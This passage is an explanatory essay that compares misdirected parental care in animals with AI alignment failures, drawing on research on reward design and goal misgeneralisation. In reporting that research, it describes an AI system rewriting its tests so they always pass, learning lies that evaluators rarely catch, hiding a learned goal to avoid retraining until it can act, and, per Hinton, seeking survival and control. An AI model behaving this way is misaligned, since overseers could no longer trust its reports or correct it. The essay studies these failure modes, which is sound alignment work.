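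Another commenter on *Thoughts about OOD alignment* asked whether becoming maternally attached to a dog was a failure of alignment. The author answered that it depends on "alignment to what?", and that pets rarely take enough from children to affect the children's welfare. That fits what dog owners with children told interviewers in Hungary, but it doesn't address owners who have no children. For them, the answer depends on whether they would otherwise have had children or helped relatives, if we use the gene standard, or on how the dog is doing, if we use the welfare standard.

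### The wrong object or poor care?

A carer can attach to the wrong individual or look after the right one badly, and either mistake can happen without the other. *How evolution succeeds and fails at value alignment* gives an example of each from birds. A cuckoo chick can make a host feed it, while in some species the absence of a single cue can stop a mother from feeding her own healthy chick. An emperor penguin that seizes another bird's chick and soon abandons it makes both mistakes.

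The same post suggests that human care is harder to switch off because it depends on many cues, so losing any one matters less. But if a few of these cues are enough to trigger care, a puppy that has those few can trigger it too. Making care robust to a missing cue may therefore also make it easier to misdirect.

Poor care can also have different causes. *What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI* argues that evolution seems to have solved alignment between parents and children, but not reliably, because many parents neglect their children. *Recreating the caring drive* attributes most parental mistakes to a lack of ability rather than of good intentions. A parent who gives a sick baby a useless remedy may care as much as one who calls a doctor.

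Whether care counts as poor also depends on the standard. Selection sometimes favours parents that let a weak chick die and feed its stronger siblings. This is good parenting by the gene standard but very bad for the weak chick by the welfare standard.

The gosling that follows a person is wrong only about whom to follow. It gives no care, and it follows the person as faithfully as it would have followed a goose. The warbler that raises a cuckoo is also caring for the wrong chick, but it looks after that chick very well.

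Adoptive parents are caring for the wrong child only by the gene and family standards, and their care is usually good. Selection did not favour caring for a dog as a child either, and most owners look after their dogs well. But an owner can love a flat-faced puppy dearly and still do harm by paying breeders to produce dogs that struggle to breathe.

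## What do the misfires imply for training AI systems?

Like an animal or human carer, an AI system could direct its care at the wrong thing or look after people in a way that harms them. Some researchers have therefore looked to birds and human parents for lessons about training AI, but they disagree about what those lessons are.

In AI training, the target corresponds to what the trainer intends the system to pursue, and the cue corresponds to what the scoring procedure can detect. Steven Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) describes two ways this training can fail. In *reward hacking*, the procedure rewards behaviour the trainer didn't intend. For example, a system that earns points when its program passes a set of tests may replace the tests with ones that always pass. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the procedure rewards the right behaviour, but the system learns a different goal that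 earned the same reward during training, and competently pursues that goal when conditions change.

Byrnes's clearest example of goal misgeneralisation is a person who avoids an addictive drug. The brain's inborn circuits would reward taking the drug, but the person has come to value other things and acts on those values. Most people would call this a success, as they would an adoptive parent's love, but a programmer who had written the reward would see an agent resisting it.

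### Several signals instead of one

*How evolution succeeds and fails at value alignment* suggests that AI training should copy the redundancy of human parental care. If a system were rewarded for many signs of a person's well-being, such as smiling and saying that everything is fine, it might learn to care about the person, because the person's well-being is the simplest thing the signs have in common.

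Using several signs works best if they fail independently. Suppose a system earns reward from three signs that a person is doing well, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three are wrong together once in 1,000 cases. But if half of each sign's errors come from a shared cause, all three are wrong in about 5% of cases, or 50 times as often.

Different signs of approval often share a cause. A smile, a thank-you and a high rating all depend on what the person believes, so a system that misled someone about their savings could earn all three. The system may also learn to produce the cue itself, because training favours whatever output earns more reward. The human evaluator would then be in the position of a bird raising a cuckoo chick, since selection favoured chicks whose calls brought more food from their hosts.

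In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes compares punishing a system for lying with punishing it for getting caught lying. The first sounds like a good idea and the second a bad one, but they are the same, because the scoring procedure can respond only to lies that somebody detects. Suppose that an undetected lie earns *g* more than the truth would, that a detected lie costs *P*, and that evaluators detect a share *d* of lies. Lying pays when

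(1 − *d*)*g* > *dP*

which means when *d* is below *g*/(*g* + *P*). If *g* = 1 and *P* = 9, training favours any kind of lie that evaluators catch less than 10% of the time. Raising the penalty to 99 lowers the limit to 1%, but no penalty lowers it to zero. Stricter evaluators may therefore leave the system with only its most convincing lies, just as stricter hosts leave cuckoos with better copies of their eggs.

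The example of superb fairy-wrens suggests using signals that are harder to fake rather than adding more signals. Their young learn a password in the egg, which is harder for a cuckoo to copy than a wide-open mouth. Similarly, one signal that an AI system cannot influence may be more useful in training than ten that it can. When the system writes a computer program, that signal might come from a set of tests that it can neither see nor edit. An equivalent is harder to think of when the system gives advice on how somebody should live.

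### What a system meets in training

A crude detector is enough for most goslings because a normal nest has a goose beside it. Jacob Cannell stated this condition explicitly when he defended proxy matching, and crane keepers act on it by wearing disguises. Trainers have much more control over what an AI system encounters than keepers have over what a chick encounters, so they could arrange for the system to learn about the right things first.

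But if the cue and the target always appear together under normal conditions, nothing in those conditions corrects a system that has learned only the cue.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how often a goal and its usual cue must differ during training for a system to learn the goal. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze, and rewarded it only for reaching the cheese. In most of the mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so a mouse that always went to that corner did equally well in them. The researchers varied the share of training mazes with the cheese somewhere else, and tested the mouse on 256 mazes where the cheese was not in the corner.

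With ordinary training, which picks mazes at random, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless about 10% of its training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was similar in a game where the mouse had to collect keys and open chests, and could learn to collect more keys than it needed. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. A small share can fail because a mouse that always goes to the corner still earns about 99% of the possible reward if only 1% of mazes have the cheese elsewhere, so training has little left to correct.

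Abdel Sadek and colleagues then had a second program choose the mazes with the highest *regret*, which is the best possible score minus the mouse's score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, regret is low when the cheese is in the corner and high when it is elsewhere, so the program chose more mazes of the second kind. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The most powerful version, which calculated the best possible score exactly, worked in all three games even when the share was one in 100,000. But a version that estimated the best score did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

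The method also assumes that the reward is still correct in the unusual mazes. That is easy to ensure when the reward is for reaching cheese, but an evaluator who judges a system's advice may be least reliable in unusual cases.

This experiment's outcome resembles that of imprinting, but its mechanism has little in common with it. A gosling follows a person because its mother was missing when it learned what to follow, whereas the cheese was present in every maze and the mouse learned a rule that worked until conditions changed. The mouse is more like the forest birds that accept cowbird eggs because accepting every egg used to be safe.

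*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) came closer to imprinting by testing whether an early goal survives later training. The agents moved through small mazes and earned reward for reaching an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, and 96 more on one object and then another. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 mazes for each pair.

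Training gave the agents no information about how to choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a chess-style rating for each agent. Excluding near-ties, the ratings correctly predicted the agent's preference in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. What an agent learned also depended on which features were easy to notice. An agent trained on red crosses went for crosses more than for red things, while one trained on red diamonds went mainly for red things.

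Early goals persisted. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the first also interfered with learning the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than one trained only on red crosses.

A simplified version of Brown and Young's mathematical model explains these results. Let an object's value be the sum of the weights on its colour and shape, and suppose that training raises both weights equally until the goal object is worth 4. An agent trained on red diamonds ends with a weight of 2 on red and 2 on diamonds. A red cross is then already worth 2 because it is red, so training on it adds only 1 to red and 1 to crosses:

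| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In this version, the order of training decides whether the agent prefers diamonds or crosses. Overall, though, order had only a small effect. In a larger set of 298 agents, the full model correctly predicted 87.7% of clear preferences, compared with 87.1% for a version that left out the order of training and 77.3% for one that used only the last stage.

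Chicks that switch to a second object also tend to keep some of their first preference, and in O'Reilly and Johnson's simulated network, features shared with a first object interfere with learning about a second. But Brown and Young's agents learned from reward, which chicks don't need to imprint, and had no sensitive period. Brown and Young also tested only one type of network, on simple mazes, and trained only one agent on each sequence. Their results are a reason to expect that earlier stages of training will influence what a large AI system later pursues, but we can't determine from them how large that influence will be.

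Even perfect control over training would not determine what happens afterwards. A gosling's mother looks much the same all summer, but a capable AI system could change its own surroundings by inventing things and influencing people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a model, not a forecast, of AI systems that reproduce and sometimes fail. If people mainly restore the aligned systems after failures, selection can favour alignment even if it slows reproduction in normal times. But alignment can erode once people lift restrictions on how the systems operate, and systems that no longer need people to restore them can keep spreading while the human population declines.

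In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes a dilemma that resembles the question of when a sensitive period should close. Suppose trainers label examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, and these labels shape what a system is drawn to. If the system keeps learning from new labels forever, it will eventually reach situations, perhaps involving new technology, where the labels no longer mark what the trainers meant. If it stops learning from them, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. The same drift could leave a gosling with an outdated picture of its mother. Byrnes dislikes both options but leans towards continuing to update, partly because people already live that way.

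### Rewards modelled on human sympathy

Byrnes thinks the most important decision in training the kind of AI he studies is the choice of *reward function*, the part of the program that calculates reward. It is usually short, but small changes to it have large effects. A program that earns +1 for winning at Reversi and −1 for losing gets better and better at winning as it trains, but if the programmer swaps the signs, it becomes extremely good at losing. Yet Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning, or training by reward, spends only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be.

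In December 2025 he called for a field of research on this question and suggested starting with the human brain. People sometimes care about one another, and he thinks inborn drives are a large part of the reason, so at least one reward function can produce care. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* supports this approach, arguing that the brain's inborn steering system determines what its learning system is trained to learn.

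In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes calls one of these drives *Sympathy Reward*. It makes a person feel good when a friend seems happy and bad when a friend seems to suffer. A second drive, *Approval Reward*, makes people enjoy being liked and admired, and is the source of pride. Both can respond to thoughts as well as sights, so a person can feel worse just from realising that an absent friend must be lonely.

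In Byrnes's example, genes can build a circuit that detects a spider in view, but not one that directly detects a person's knowledge that a spider is behind them. If the inborn reaction came only from seeing a spider and never from thinking about one, people would learn to close their eyes. Most AI reward functions have this weakness, because they respond only to what a system visibly does. A reward that responded to the system's thoughts could in principle penalise a plan to deceive someone, even if nobody would have caught the lie.

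Human sympathy is not a reliable model, though. Byrnes thinks people have inborn detectors for other people, which respond to cues such as faces, walking movements, speech and gentle touch. These detectors can misfire, as when somebody worries about a teddy bear's feelings. Byrnes gives the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA. People can also make the opposite and more dangerous error of feeling little for those they see as enemies, unimportant or less than human.

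People also have a motive to make this second error. Seeing someone suffer is unpleasant, and looking away relieves the feeling just as well as helping does, often with less effort. An AI system with Sympathy Reward could similarly avoid a penalty by learning not to notice suffering, whereas a reed warbler gains nothing by failing to notice its own chick. Sympathy can also leave a carer open to manipulation by anyone who displays the right emotion, as a hungry cuckoo does.

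Strong sympathy could be dangerous even if it had the right object. Byrnes imagines a powerful system that cares only about pleasure and straps everyone to tables with heroin drips. He hopes that something like Approval Reward would prevent this by making the system proud to respect people's wishes. In a debate he writes between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist objects that pride may keep people honest only because they might get caught, and so would fail in a system too powerful to catch. The optimist replies that some people try to live up to the standards of a cartoon character, who can never catch them. Byrnes concludes that motives of this kind can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the designers get the setup right.

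He suggests that such a system would first need concepts of human emotions, which it might form by watching many videos. Engineers would then find those concepts inside the system and label them. Detectors for faces and speech would help it keep people in mind, and conversations with chosen people would give it someone to please. He notes that this is more control than parents have over whom their teenagers admire.

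This plan is far from finished. Byrnes's favourite version is a system that enjoys working out the truth and telling people about it, even when they would rather not hear it. He writes of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but says the others he can think of seem worse. He also says we should not simply copy human drives, because they evolved in creatures with human bodies who grow up in human cultures.

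Some readers doubt that reward explains so much. Byrnes pointed out that people learn to drive quickly, while companies have spent billions of dollars teaching AI to do it. Commenters replied that learner drivers already have years of experience of the world, and that people spent a century designing roads and cars to suit human abilities. If kindness also depends heavily on upbringing and institutions, copying the inborn drives may not reproduce it.

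Another reader suggested relying on risk aversion instead of care. A strongly risk-averse system might accept a small, certain payment rather than gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied that such a system might also prefer to please people with bad advice, because they might reject good advice.

### Machines as mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, made a simpler proposal at the Ai4 conference in August 2025. He argued that intelligent AI systems will soon try to stay alive and gain more control, and that people will not be able to dominate them. According to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, he said the only example we have of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". He therefore wants AI to have maternal instincts, with AI systems as the mothers and people as the babies (Fortune,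 2025).

Hinton expects that most such systems would choose to keep the instinct, because they would not want us to die. But he also said he did not know how to build it, according to Entrepreneur. He proposed the idea again in his 2026 Gödel Lecture in Vienna. He does not seem to rely on it alone, since Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

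According to TechCentral.ie, the philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. How strong this objection is depends on what the chemistry is needed for. Prolactin seems to keep an emperor penguin willing to feed a chick that it cannot see or hear, and some other signal might do the same for a machine. If the chemistry is needed for feelings, a machine without it might not love anyone, but our safety would depend on how the machine behaved.

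*Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees with Thagard about chemistry but argues that there is another problem. Simulated emotions are often strategic, whereas a mother's care does not depend on what she gets in return. A machine that only simulated care might therefore stop acting caringly when its incentives changed.

The technical reply in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) is that care must come before the machine's own reward. Suppose a machine added the two together and counted serious harm to a person as a loss of 100. It would then accept any plan that harmed someone but earned more than 100. If it instead ruled out harmful plans before comparing rewards, no reward would be large enough to make it choose one.

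This answers the worry about incentives only if the rule works. The machine would still need to identify people and recognise harm to them, which are problems that animals solve imperfectly using crude cues. An absolute rule might also forbid every available action, since almost anything a powerful machine did could risk some harm.

A commenter on *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* offers house cats as the closest thing to a success, because they have stably influenced a far more intelligent species partly by exploiting its maternal instinct. The comparison supports Hinton's case, because people would not be an AI's biological children either. But it also suggests that an AI could care for people on its own terms, as people do with pets when they breed flat-faced dogs. Even a strong instinct would not guarantee that people received the care, since ewes readily raised young goats.

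Good mothers also overrule their children. *How evolution succeeds and fails at value alignment* gives the example of a girl who doesn't want to be vaccinated. A mother who wanted only to see her smile in the next minute would take her home, while one who wanted her to smile as often as possible over her lifetime would insist on the vaccination. Most people agree with the second mother, but they might not want an AI to overrule them on the same principle, especially if they couldn't understand its reasons.

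*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) raises a related danger, drawn from the writer Brian Christian, that an AI could look after us so thoroughly that it spoiled us and left us passive. On this view, good caregiving aims to produce people who can care for others and lead engaged lives themselves. A human mother usually expects her baby to grow up, but Hinton does not say in his proposal when, if ever, humans would outgrow the role of the baby.

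### What engineers can do that genes cannot

Evolution can make the genes behind imprinting mistakes a little rarer in later generations, but it can't correct a gosling that has already followed the wrong animal. Engineers can test an AI system before they release it, retrain it if they find a fault, and test it again. They can also keep a copy of the earlier version in case the new one is worse. Many misfires of the kind that would make a bird lose its brood might therefore only delay the engineers.

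Unlike genes, engineers can also inspect a network after it has learned a concept, find that concept, and connect a reward to it. Byrnes has this in mind when he suggests labelling a system's concepts of emotions. This would avoid much of the access problem, provided that the engineers identified the right concept and that it did not drift afterwards.

Language models make this easier in one respect, because they learn concepts of people, promises and harm from enormous amounts of text before trainers begin to shape their behaviour. A gosling has nothing comparable when it hatches. But a model can have a concept without acting on it. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* says that early training on text produces potential behaviour, and later training selects which behaviour you get.

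A language model has presumably learned both what it means to be honest and what it means to seem honest. Being honest and seeming honest may earn the same approval, and Byrnes suspects that seeming honest is easier to learn because it has a more immediate effect on how people react. Brown and Young's agents faced a small version of this problem. An agent trained on red diamonds could detect both the colour and the shape, and the reward was consistent with pursuing either, but the agent learned to pursue mainly the colour.

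It is unclear how far Byrnes's warnings apply to language models. He is mainly concerned with a future kind of AI that learns as the brain does. In a July 2026 post, he argues that language models still get most of their ability from imitation rather than reward. He thinks his argument about undetected lies would apply equally to later models if nearly all their competence came from reward.

Testing can also be less reliable for a capable AI system than for a chick. A chick that has imprinted on a red box runs towards it, and the experimenter can measure how far. An AI system that had learned the wrong goal might recognise that revealing it would lead to retraining, and behave well until it had a chance to act on the goal. Engineers could not then rely on the test and would have to find the goal inside the network.
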